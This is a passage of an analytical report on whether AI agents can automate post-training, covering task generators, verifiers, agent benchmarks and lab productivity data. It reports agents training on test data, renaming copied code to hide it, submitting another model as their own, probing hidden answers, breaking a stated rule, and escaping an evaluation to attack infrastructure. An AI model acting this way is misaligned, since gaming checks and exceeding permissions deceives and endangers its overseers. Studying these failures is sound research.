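The combination scored highest at every model size on both benchmarks. On a third benchmark, where every score was below 13%, it tied with the language model alone at the smallest size and scored highest at the other two. The verifier matters enough that, on τ²-bench, training the largest model with either method alone left it at least five points worse than no training.

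A program can mark a good attempt as failed because the simulated application malfunctioned, while a judging model without the database can't confirm what the attempt did. Of 100 sampled environments, 74 contained at least one bug, and the bugs made 14% of tasks impossible. The smallest model never solved 27% of its training tasks. Wang, Xu and colleagues take this as a sign of real difficulty, but some of those tasks were probably broken.

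They also had models judge the same 100 attempts five times each. GPT-5.1's reward changed 9.2% of the time, and the open model Qwen3.5's changed 23.7%. The stronger judge was more consistent, but a judge can be consistently wrong. Judging cost about $1.80 for a training step of up to 1,024 attempts, a tiny amount compared with the cost of the rollouts.

A formal verifier checks code much more strictly than tests do, by proving whether the code meets a written specification for every possible input. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used one to score training attempts, with partial credit for each part of the proof that succeeded. Models can still cheat by weakening the specification or by telling the verifier to assume what they were supposed to prove, so a separate audit scored such attempts below honest but unfinished ones.

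Training raised the share of held-out programs that a model could write and prove correct from 66.1% to 93.5% on one benchmark. With a plain pass-or-fail reward, the share reached only 71.0%. Someone has to supply the specifications for this training, and a proof can't show that a specification describes what the user wanted. In a set of models of real Python projects, the median specification was 117 lines long.

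### Fixing the answer before writing the question

Most generators write a task first and work out the answer afterward. AutoGym, by Noronha and colleagues, reverses the order. It starts with a blueprint that lists the facts needed for the answer, the steps that lead to it and the conditions the verifier will check. It then creates the database and the final question.

In the purchasing example, the blueprint lists the deliveries and the policy table that the answer depends on, along with the planned traps. The traps are an 85% standard that applies to a different measure, eight records belonging to suppliers that have moved to another region, and a search tool that returns only 50 of the 96 relevant deliveries at a time. After building the database, the software calculates the answer from the data rather than using the number the model proposed. Another check confirms that the traps don't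 change the answer and that no other answer is equally defensible. If something is missing, the system repairs that part.

The repairs show how easily a broken task can be mistaken for a hard one. In one configuration, AutoGym produced 350 candidate tasks, of which 57% were hard for Claude Opus 4.6 (an average score below 0.3). After three rounds of repair, 280 tasks remained, of which 39% were hard. The number of hard tasks fell from about 200 to 109, so nearly half of the apparent difficulty came from faults in the tasks.

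Human inspectors still examined every task that AutoGym kept, to confirm that the answer was reachable and that the verifier matched the question. For comparison, the team generated 300 tasks with Agent World Model and rejected 28% of them in a manual review, which left 217.

AutoGym's tasks cost $2 to $8 each, excluding human inspection, against an estimated $500 to $1,000 for an expert's work. The evidence on training is thin. An 8-billion-weight model's reward rose steadily over 500 steps on AutoGym tasks, but reward would also rise if the model were learning to fool the verifier. The experiment didn't include a test on outside tasks, which would distinguish this from real improvement.

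### Choosing what to train on next

Agents can also help keep tasks at the right difficulty as a model improves. AutoGym has settings for how many steps a task needs, how vaguely the question is worded and how many traps the data contains. With low settings, 10% of tasks were hard for Claude Opus 4.6 and 35% were medium (an average score between 0.3 and 0.8). With higher settings, 39% were hard and 10% were medium. Raising the settings mostly replaced medium tasks with hard ones, some of which may be too hard to learn from.

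The system can also adjust task difficulty. It runs the model on a batch of tasks, groups the results by skill, and makes tasks easier for skills where the model scores below 0.3 and harder where it scores above 0.8. When Noronha and colleagues fed it the failures of the open model gpt-oss-120b, it produced 92 tasks about dates and schedules. About 41% were medium or hard for that model, compared with 11% for Claude Opus 4.6, so the tasks did target a gap in the weaker model's skills.

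Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Trainee to Trainer*, went further and let the model being trained redesign its own environment, a grid puzzle in which several characters must reach their goals without colliding or falling into holes. A generator makes the puzzles in eight grid sizes. Each size has its own settings for how many puzzles to make, how many cells are holes and how many puzzles require a character to wait.

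A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on 4,000 puzzles with two characters. Software then tested the model and sorted its failures by type and grid size. The model used this breakdown to write the settings for the next 4,000 puzzles. The cycle ran for three rounds. The final test used puzzles with more characters than the model had trained on.

| Percentage of valid solutions | 3 characters | 4 characters | 5 characters |
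|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 14.8 | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| Random settings, never changed | 40.4 | 26.7 | 15.1 |
| Settings written by the untrained model | 45.2 | 27.6 | 16.0 |
| Settings written by the model being trained | 51.7 | 33.1 | 18.7 |

Most of the gain came from RL itself, but choosing the settings well added 4 to 11 points over random ones. The trained model also chose better settings than the untrained one. The untrained model first put all the training on the four smallest grids, while the trained model spread it across all sizes and gave only 5% to the largest grid, where it was learning little.

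This is a small version of a model improving its own training, but people did much of the work that made it succeed. They built the generator, scoring rules and failure reports, and the model could change only the settings. They also tried six ways of presenting the information. When the model also got a full description of the RL algorithm, it solved 38.8% of the three-character puzzles, fewer than with random settings. The team compared the six versions on the same tests it used for the final results, which probably overstates how well the best one performs.

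The paper says the trained model also designed environments better than larger models such as GPT-5.4. Its results tables seem to score those models on solving the puzzles, so the tables don't support that claim.

### Lasting human work or one more skill

People who see verification as the lasting bottleneck can point to the human review behind the best results. Inspectors checked every AutoGym task and rejected more than a quarter of the Agent World Model tasks. This review also has to be repeated, because a verifier that worked for one model may contain a pattern that the next model exploits. Someone also has to decide what counts as done, since software can test whether a verifier matches a blueprint or specification but not whether the blueprint describes what a purchasing manager needs. If the same model writes the task and the answer key and then judges the result, as GPT-5 did in Agent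 World Model, one misunderstanding can affect all three.

On the other view, checking is a skill that models are acquiring like any other, and people aren't especially good at it. *Veritas* (2026) reports an audit of the official verifiers of several benchmarks. In one coding benchmark with handwritten checks, the verifiers for 36 of the 106 tasks examined gave full marks to the correct solution with a piece removed. In another benchmark, 27 of 82 verifiers accepted a wrong answer or rejected a right one. An AI agent did part of the audit by proposing faults. A second agent tried to refute them, and the team counted only faults it confirmed by running the verifier.

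Other audits had similar results. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026), Wang, Bianchi and colleagues had an agent examine 168 benchmarks, and it found serious problems in more than a quarter of the tasks. Experts checked the agent's findings. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes an AI auditor that found 83.3% of the problems experts had identified in a set of biology tasks, along with some that human reviewers had missed. Auditing 50 tasks cost less than $15.

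If 26% of tasks are faulty and an automatic auditor catches 83% of those, roughly 6% of the remaining tasks would still be faulty. That would be tolerable if the remaining faulty verifiers only rejected some good attempts, which mostly slows learning, but much worse if they shared a loophole. The estimate also assumes that the experts found every fault, and an auditor can't be scored on faults nobody knows about.

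Agents are also getting close to human graders when they judge whole projects. In *RECLAIM* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 graded 396 attempts to reproduce the results of machine-learning papers, and people graded the same attempts without seeing its scores. Their agreement had an F1 score of 0.82, where 1 is perfect. If the model wrongly passed attempts as often as it wrongly failed them, people would have rejected about 18% of the attempts it passed. That accuracy is good enough for comparing agents, but RL on hard tasks would reward many wrong attempts.

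The evidence favors having agents do most of the searching for faults while people decide unclear cases and what the tasks should be. Egashira and colleagues' experiment suggests that accurate checking may not have to cover every training step. Using the perfect verifier on one step in ten largely repaired the runs that had stalled, although the run that collapsed needed it on every second step. Even one step in ten means checking 12,800 attempts over a 500-step run. At five minutes each, that would take people more than 1,000 hours, so the accurate verifier would have to be a program or a costly model.

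Human review time therefore determines the speedup. Noronha and colleagues estimate that an expert needs 60 to 90 minutes to write a task. If agents do everything else and a person spends 10 minutes checking each task, they can produce 6 to 9 times as many tasks per hour. With 30 minutes of checking, that falls to 2 to 3 times, however fast the agents write code. A much larger speedup would require labs to train on tasks that no person has checked. None of these studies directly tested whether agents can replace human checkers by training one model on tasks checked only by agents and another on tasks checked by people, then comparing the two on work outside those tasks.

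## Can agents run post-training from start to finish?

Building environments and checking verifiers are only parts of post-training. Someone also has to pick the data and the method, launch the runs, read the results and decide what to try next. If agents could do all of that, premise 5 (that no other step holds progress back) would look much stronger. Several groups tested this in 2026 by giving an agent a model and a target and letting it work on its own.

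### Ten hours on one chip

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) gave each agent a small base model, one H100 chip, internet access and 10 hours to raise the model's score on one test as much as possible. Agents received no starter code, data or settings. The benchmark paired four base models with seven tests, for 28 combinations. The rules barred agents from training on the test questions, changing the evaluation software or submitting a different model. A language model read the code from each run, and any run it flagged for cheating received the base model's original score.

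In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve a Google model with four billion weights on HumanEval, the set of short programming problems. It found a public dataset, wrote a filter to remove HumanEval problems, and started training on about 203,000 examples. Training hit a time limit after almost six hours, when it was 38% done. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, finished that run, and tracked down a missing file that had stopped the model from loading. The model scored 28.7%. With 48 minutes left, the agent trained on 30,000 examples and raised the score to 37.3%. The model fees came to $4.62. An experienced person would probably have timed a few steps before starting the long run, but the agent recovered without help.

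Over all 28 pairs, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the untrained models and 51.1% for the versions that the models' developers post-trained. The average gives more weight to tests on which the developers gained least.

The 7.5% starting score is misleadingly low because the untrained models often knew an answer but didn't give it in the expected format. On science questions where guessing would score 25%, they scored 8.5%. When the prompt included a few worked examples, the untrained models averaged 18.1%, so ten hours of an agent's work added only about 5 points to what a better prompt achieves. Rank and colleagues expect that agents can reach about 30% mainly by teaching format and instruction-following, and that getting near 50% will probably take distillation, RL or new methods.

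Agents sometimes beat a model's developers on narrow targets. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained the Google model to 89% on BFCL, a tool-calling test, while Google's own release scored 67%. But the agent's model only had to do well on that one test, while Google wanted a general assistant.

### Newer scores

The later conference version of *PostTrainBench* puts the best agent at 27.9%. *TrainExplorer* (November 2026), from several Chinese universities and Alibaba, reports higher scores for newer models and for its own system, which runs on the open model GLM-5.2. The table gives averages over the four base models.

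| Test | Untrained | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.6 Sol | TrainExplorer | Developers' versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls (BFCL) | 1.5 | 75.9 | 94.4 | 92.0 | 85.0 |
| Grade-school math | 20.4 | 41.0 | 69.5 | 78.5 | 87.0 |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | 12.8 | 24.7 | 64.0 | 59.0 | 71.5 |
| Graduate-level science | 8.5 | 25.5 | 30.1 | 31.8 | 36.2 |
| Medical conversations | 9.5 | 18.8 | 27.4 | 30.9 | 43.3 |
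| Creative writing | 1.3 | 7.8 | 26.4 | 34.7 | 70.2 |
| Competition math (AIME 2025) | 1.7 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 11.4 | 29.2 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 23.2 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 51.1 |

Agents have improved quickly at post-training. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, closed about 6% of the gap between the untrained models and the developers' versions. Opus 4.6 closed 36% and GPT-5.6 Sol closed 66%. The comparison doesn't include the strongest models of late 2026.

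Agents still do worst on competition math and creative writing, the two tests that depend most on RL and judging models, which are the harder parts of modern post-training. They have nearly caught up on tests where fine-tuning on public data is enough.

### Agents seldom choose reinforcement learning

Every agent that Rank and colleagues tested relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning. Only Claude agents used RL, always as a second stage after fine-tuning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried GRPO in 33% of its tasks and Opus 4.6 in 3%. The agents rewrote their training scripts up to ten times but mostly changed the data or settings and kept the same method.

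*Agent^2 RL-Bench* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is a test that fine-tuning alone shouldn't solve. It has six tasks on three levels, and each level requires a component that the level below doesn't. At the lowest level, the agent trains a model against fixed rules. At the highest, the model acts in a live environment, and the agent has to collect the model's rollouts and train on them as they come in.

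Results varied widely by task and by the model driving the agent. On ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, one agent raised a model's score from 5.97 to 93.28 by fine-tuning it briefly and then running GRPO on live rollouts. On DeepSearchQA, which tests answers to research questions, the gain was 2.75 points, which is within the noise. Changing the model that drove the agent, while keeping the same software around it, could change the improvement on an interactive task from almost nothing to 78 points. Across the benchmark, supervised methods usually gave the best final result under the fixed budget, and RL on live rollouts did so only on ALFWorld.

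The agents' preference for fine-tuning may simply be sensible. The s1 project's seven GPU-hours of fine-tuning beat RL runs that used far more compute. Khatri and colleagues' shortest comparison runs for RL took about 3,500 GPU-hours, 350 times what an agent gets in ten hours on one chip. An engineer with the same limits would probably choose fine-tuning too, so we can't judge from these tests how well agents would run RL at a lab's scale.

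*TrainExplorer* gives better evidence of a real weakness, that agents stick with their first plan. Claude Code running GLM-5.2 switched strategy in 9.5% of cases. With the same model, the paper's system switched in 37.5% of cases and scored 7.3 points higher. The system searches a library of more than 300 papers for methods before it starts, then changes one component at a time to see which change helped. In a test on one small base model, it scored 37.8 with both features, 34.2 without the one-change rule and 32.5 without the library.

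Another system in the same comparison, AutoTrainess, gives an agent tools that package people's knowledge of how to train models. It raised GPT-5.4's average from 19.0 to 26.9. Both gains come from software that people designed around the agent, so human know-how still helps a good deal here, though people only have to write it down once.

### Training on the test

Rank and colleagues used a model to judge whether agents had trained on test material. It raised 23 flags among the agents they added last, 12 of them in 84 runs of Opus 4.6, the highest scorer.

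MiniMax M2.5 loaded the science test and repeated it ten times so that the model would memorize it. Opus 4.6 copied test problems into a training script and, in one case, renamed the functions, which made the copying harder to spot. It also looked up which test questions its model had failed and wrote training examples aimed at them. After several failed training attempts, Kimi K2.5 submitted Alibaba's finished model as its own work.

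Some violations look more like carelessness. The public copy of BFCL labels its test questions "train", and GPT-5.1 Codex Max often used them without noticing the problem. About two and a half hours into one run, the same agent wrote down that it wasn't allowed to generate training data with an OpenAI key it had been given for scoring. At about seven hours it did so anyway, probably because the rule was no longer in its context.

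Runs flagged for cheating were scored as if the agent had done nothing, so the averages understate what agents could have achieved honestly on those pairs. They may overstate it elsewhere, because the judging model could have missed some cheating. In practice, a lab needs someone to audit the agents' work. A model that memorized its test seems successful until it is tested on new questions, and by then the lab may have built other experiments on it.

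### Supervising a strong model with a weak one

The most striking result of this kind is Anthropic's *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents the open problem of how to train a strong model when only a weaker model is available to label the training data. The problem stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. It is also a small post-training problem, since the agents had to find the best way to use unreliable labels.

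The weak teacher was a model with half a billion weights, and the strong student had four billion. The main task was to predict which of two chat answers people would prefer. Wen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the teacher and a student with correct labels a method recovers:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{teacher's accuracy}}{\text{accuracy with correct labels} - \text{teacher's accuracy}}$$

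For example, if the teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct labels is right 80% of the time, a student that reaches 70% has recovered half of the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 23%. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing their findings and code, and recovered 97%. Their work took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000 in model fees and computing, or $22 per agent-hour.

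One of the agents' methods recovered 78%. For each example, it estimates how likely the teacher's label is to be wrong, using features such as the teacher's confidence. It combines that estimate with the strong model's own guess to produce a better label, trains the student on the better labels, and then repeats this with the student's predictions. Wen and colleagues say that understanding and checking the agents' ideas took them far less time than coming up with the ideas would have.

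The gap between 97% and 23% overstates the agents' advantage. The agents could build on the researchers' code, and Anthropic describes their five days of work as coming after the researchers' seven. The researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. The costs may also have been similar. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days would work 112 hours, which would cost $16,800 at $150 an hour, excluding computing.

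The agents could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, which let them optimize against the test set. Some tried many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score best. Others worked out the hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. On a separate coding task, agents ran the code they were supposed to judge. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, and when they closed some loopholes, the agents found new ones.

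Wen and colleagues therefore tried two methods on mathematics and coding data, adjusting only the settings. The best method worked on both, while the other worked on mathematics but not coding. They also adapted the label-correcting method to Claude Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's production training system, where the best version gained half a point, which is within the noise.

That is one attempt with one method, and Wen and colleagues attribute part of the failure to how they ran it. The method needs the strong model's own guesses, which they collected in only the simplest way, as a one-token choice between two answers. But they also say that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the data and models they started with. A lab would need to repeat the search on a much larger model, at much greater cost, or accept that many discoveries made on smaller models won't carry over.

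The 800 agent-hours don't include the work people did. People built the datasets, removed patterns that would have given the answers away, and gave each of the nine agents a different broad direction. Agents without assigned directions soon converged on a few ideas, such as having the student label its own data, and finished with a lower score. But the agents did worse when people prescribed a fixed sequence of steps, which fits what *TrainExplorer* found about sticking to a first plan. Agents seem to benefit from outside help that widens their choice of methods, and they need much less help carrying a method out.

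Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in this kind of research is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can't overfit. Designing evaluations is part of environment labor, so automating the rest of post-training could make the human labor in premise 2 scarcer.

### The same agents on pretraining tasks

The argument depends on faster software work helping post-training more than it helps pretraining. One test is whether agents do better at post-training tasks than at pretraining tasks.

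Anthropic gives each new Claude model a program that trains a small language model and asks it to make the program faster. Claude made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025 and 52 times as fast in April 2026. A 52-fold speedup is possible only if the original program wasted most of its time. Leading labs have already spent years working on their training code, so these results may make pretraining code look easier to speed up than it is at those labs.

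METR (2026) started from code that people had already optimized heavily for the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss on eight H100 chips as quickly as possible. Contributors cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes. METR gave six models up to $10,000 each, including chip costs, and had them try to improve a March 2026 record of about 86 seconds.

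To compare the agents with people, METR defines an expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. Below it, the agent is the better value, and above it the person is. From interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates, METR puts the cost of a 1% speedup at about 16 hours of human work, or $2,500. An agent's horizon is therefore the budget $E$ at which

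$$\text{agent's speedup in percent} = \frac{E}{2{,}500}$$

Opus 4.8 had the longest horizon, about $3,300, which corresponds to a speedup of 1.3%. GPT-5.5's horizon was $2,300. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 had horizons of zero, because their apparent gains disappeared when METR reran their code. By the end of its budget, Opus 4.8 had gained about 1.5%, while $10,000 of human work would have gained about 4%.

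The contest's maintainer would have accepted roughly 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's, and described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". Some of the changes were still good. For example, GPT-5.5 timed each training step, found that data loading was slow and rewrote it.

The horizons depend heavily on the cost of human work, which METR considers very uncertain. If a 1% speedup took $1,000 of human work, Opus 4.8's horizon would be $120, and if it took $10,000, the horizon would be $14,400. The horizons measure agents working alone. An engineer using an agent might do better than either would separately, and this arrangement is closer to how labs work.

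Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR attributes this partly to its own setup, which gave every agent 32 chips all the time, and thinks cheaper experiments wouldn't have raised the final speedup much. Two human contributors spent only about $3,000 to $4,000 each on chips for all of their records, and one said that ideas were the bottleneck. So labor limited progress on this small pretraining problem, even though the argument treats pretraining research as limited by compute.

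### Whether post-training is easier for agents

Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* covers 153 runs of a related contest, in which agents improve the optimizer, the part of the training code that updates the weights. It reports how much of the gap between a baseline and the human record each model closed. Six of its models also appear in *TrainExplorer*'s table, so we can calculate a similar percentage for post-training. Our table gives this percentage for two baselines, the untrained models' score of 7.5% and the 18.1% they scored with worked examples in the prompt.

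| Model | Post-training gap closed, from 7.5% | Post-training gap closed, from 18.1% | NanoGPT gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66% | 55% | 36% |
| Opus 4.8 | 58% | 45% | 39% |
| Kimi K3 | 56% | 42% | 52% |
| GLM-5.2 | 55% | 41% | 20% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45% | 28% | 8% |
| Grok 4.5 | 37% | 16% | 25% |

All six models did better at post-training when measured from the lower starting point, but Kimi K3 and Grok 4.5 did better at pretraining when measured from the higher one. Some models also used different agent software in each contest. Most of these models therefore have a real advantage at post-training, but it depends partly on an arbitrary choice of baseline.

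The human standards differ as well. The NanoGPT record is the best result from many people working on that problem, while the developers' versions in the post-training test are general assistants that nobody tuned for the seven tests. A fairer standard for post-training would be higher, so the agents would have closed less of the gap.

The starting point matters at least as much as the kind of work. Opus 4.8 closed 39% of the gap when it started from Prime Intellect's baseline but managed only about 1.5% when it started from METR's heavily optimized record. Agents are good at bringing neglected code or an untrained model up to a decent standard, but much weaker at improving work that experts have already spent a long time on. Many experts have worked on a lab's post-training, so METR's result may be a better guide than the post-training scores to what agents could do there.

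Short time limits make the comparison even harder. In the post-training test, agents reached 10–12% after one hour, and Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five hours. Rank and colleagues dropped a 20-hour version because the agents often quit before ten hours. Pretraining gains took longer. Prime Intellect reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 had closed 41% of the gap after 24 hours and 82% after almost nine days. A ten-hour limit therefore favors tasks with easy early gains, such as teaching a model to answer in the right format.

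Small budgets also make it easy to overlook the cost of compute. For all 28 post-training pairs, Opus 4.6's fees were about $600 to $750 and the chips cost up to $840, so compute was up to 58% of the total. With OpenAI's cheaper agents, whose fees were under $35, compute could be more than 95%. On these figures, post-training depends on compute at least as much as the NanoGPT contest does. At a lab's scale, one RL comparison can cost tens of thousands of dollars, and an agent that proposes more ideas will need more comparisons.

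Post-training might still suit agents better than pretraining. METR expects some post-training improvements to be cheap to check, whereas a lab may have to spend millions of dollars on compute before it knows whether a pretraining change works on its largest models. Agents need rapid checks to improve something by trial and error. But the failed transfer to Claude Sonnet 4 is a warning that a cheap check on a small model can give the wrong answer.

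A study of post-training modeled on METR's NanoGPT study would be more informative than another leaderboard. It would need a few experienced engineers to work with the same models and chips as the agents, on budgets rising from ten GPU-hours to several thousand. It would also have to start from a model that a good team had already post-trained, because labs want to improve models like that.

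## What OpenAI and Anthropic report about their own research

Benchmarks test agents working alone on small budgets, whereas lab researchers direct many agents at once and have far more computing power. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both published data on how their own researchers work with agents. This data is the most direct evidence on premise 5, that nothing else holds progress back once software gets built faster. Both companies sell coding agents and chose which figures to release, but some of those figures count against the premise.

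### Agent time and experiments at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on September 6, covers everyone in the company's research organization, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. At the start of the year, the median researcher made modest use of coding agents. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of tokens a day at customer prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000.

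OpenAI also added up how long its agents ran and got 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor, up from less than one before June. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* converts this to 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day, with many agents running in parallel. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described the ratio as more than three days of research output per human day, but it measures running time, so an agent that spends five hours on a dead end adds as much to the total as one that spends five hours fixing a training bug.

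The spending figures are also hard to interpret. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, noticed that daily spending per researcher stayed at about $150 to $165 into July, then rose to about $600 by late August. He guesses that staff had just gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, part of the increase may reflect a higher price per token.

The number of experiments is a better measure of research itself. Experiments per active experimenter rose during 2026 and in August reached the highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. The company's computing power also grew a lot in that time, and OpenAI doesn't claim to know how much of the increase in experiments came from agents.

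OpenAI released more data on November 18 in a second report also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled *The jagged frontier*. A forum user, Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, read its charts as showing that lines of code per contributor rose eightfold while experiments per researcher nearly leveled out. If writing code had been holding up experiments, eight times as much code should have led to many more of them. A shortage of chips or of good ideas about what to run seems a likelier limit. But counting experiments gives a ten-minute test the same weight as a week-long run, so OpenAI's researchers could also be running larger or better-prepared experiments.

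Agents do seem to have reduced researchers' need for colleagues' help with broken experiments. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for this purpose, but attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts to one of the main internal channels for technical help also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took up the questions. Troubleshooting can be the slow part of post-training, as it was when Z.ai's model collapsed after a few steps of RL. Typing code faster wouldn't shorten that kind of delay, so these declines are better evidence for premise 5 than the amount of code is.

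Longer tasks often still need human help. In the six months before the September report, researchers stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI didn't say how long the interventions took, so the time saved is unclear. A researcher who spends ten minutes steering a six-hour task saves 97% of the time, while one who spends two hours saves 67%.

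The November report estimated how often agents succeeded with no help at all, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026):

| Tasks that would take a person | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Some of the improvement may come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded unaided 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs models efficiently (inference and serving code). The low rate on inference code matters for RL because every rollout is inference, so faster code gets more rollouts from the same chips. Agents may still be useful for this work, since an engineer can correct them as they go.

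Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such internal data with forecasts based on benchmarks. Extrapolating from benchmarks, he finds that leading models in September 2026 should succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take people 26.7 hours. His central estimate from OpenAI's internal data is about 12 minutes and his estimate from Google's is about 9 minutes, so the benchmark figure is 133 and 177 times as long. Some of the tasks that researchers assign may be impossible, which would keep any agent from reaching 80%, so the internal estimates probably understate what agents can do. They still suggest that people at both companies have to check or correct a lot of the agents' work.

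### Code and judgment at Anthropic

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of that year as in 2024. As of May, Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged, up from the low single digits before February 2025.

Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Some of the code is also for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude shipped over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought this would have taken a person four years, but without agents the company would probably have left the errors alone, so the fixes didn't speed up the next model by four years. METR infers from the same eightfold figure that researchers plausibly produce more than twice as much as they would without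 AI.

That total gain, counting coding and everything else, is the researcher uplift. If coding takes up half of a person's day and becomes four times as fast while the other work takes as long as before, the uplift is only 1.6. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent claimed an uplift of about 4 from Mythos Preview, then a new model, compared with having no AI at all. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway.

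Anthropic expects that the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. METR (2026) had already found that a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report was weak evidence because of its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, the claim would mean AI helps as much as getting four hours of work from every employee for each hour they now work, including time spent in meetings and thinking. The post describes this as very unlikely.

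Anthropic has also found steps that didn't speed up. Human code review became a bottleneck as the amount of code grew, and staff now come up with far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. Anthropic cites Amdahl's law, the rule that the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the whole. This is also why infinitely fast coding produced only 67% more environments in the ten-day example. Agents can take over some reviewing. In a retrospective test, an automated Claude review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

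Claude can be very good at tracing faults. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little else. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the debugging flag responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours. A person would have needed two to three days. Anthropic chose this example, so it may not be typical, but it is consistent with the decline in support requests at OpenAI.

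The evidence on research judgment is weaker. Anthropic took 129 moments in real sessions where a researcher had gone down an unhelpful path, showed Claude models only the work up to that point, and asked them what to do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than what the researcher had done. It preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64%. On 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. So the models can often improve on a bad decision, but a lab that always followed their advice would replace many good decisions with worse ones.

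Anthropic doesn't think a lack of judgment would stop AI from speeding up research, because most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. It says progress depends mostly on tools and resources, which determine how fast researchers can run experiments and how many they can run at once. This supports premise 4 but makes premise 5 harder to defend. If the number of experiments sets the pace, then once code takes almost no effort to produce, the supply of chips will limit progress.

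### Why the records can't isolate post-training

OpenAI sorts its agents' work using Epoch AI's taxonomy, which divides AI research into six phases. The examples in the table are invented.

| Phase | What it covers | In pretraining | In post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, continue or fund | How much compute the next base model gets | Which office skill to train next |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering plans | A plan for a new text filter | A plan for giving partial credit |
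| Build | Code and datasets | The filter itself | An imitation of expense software, with its verifiers |
| Run | Training, evaluation, hardware and serving | Watching the loss during a run | Running rollouts and catching crashed containers |
| Analyze | Experiments, models, deployment and outside work | Comparing two mixtures of text | Reading rollouts for signs of reward hacking |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status and decisions | Reporting a result to the team behind the main run | Telling a vendor why its tasks failed |

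In January, agents' tokens went mostly to research and infrastructure code. By August, token use had grown in every category, notably in technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a tiny share. Token counts exaggerate the gap between planning and coding, because a decision about what to train next might fit in a paragraph while the code for it might run to thousands of lines. Still, the growth outside coding matters for premise 5, which requires agents to speed up the steps around the code.

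The taxonomy can't show whether post-training gained more than pretraining, because each of its phases includes work on both. For example, writing a verifier for post-training and writing a text filter for pretraining both count under Build. Anthropic's code figures cover the whole company and would also include work on its products. So neither record is enough to test the claim that faster coding helps post-training most.

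OpenAI may have some of the relevant data. It tallies researchers' effort by research area, and EconoTimes reports that contributions to safety and alignment grew by 77% from January to September, the largest absolute rise of any area. OpenAI links the rise to new hires, staff moving into safety work and the aftermath of a security incident in July. For this report's question, a similar tally for environments, verifiers and pretraining data, alongside the gains from each, would be far more useful than another count of lines of code.

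### The summer pause in RL training

In July 2026, agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke out and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's security response created a small natural experiment, because it changed what the company could train. On July 20, after finding that agents had also compromised its own research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the container service that its training relied on. It then restored the service with much tighter restrictions, and it paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment.

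RL compute fell sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows to fit the new restrictions. The chips were still available, so security rules and engineering work limited RL during those weeks. Faster coding presumably shortened the rebuilding, but OpenAI doesn't say by how much. Its chart covers only RL, so it doesn't show whether the chips RL stopped using went to pretraining or to serving agents.

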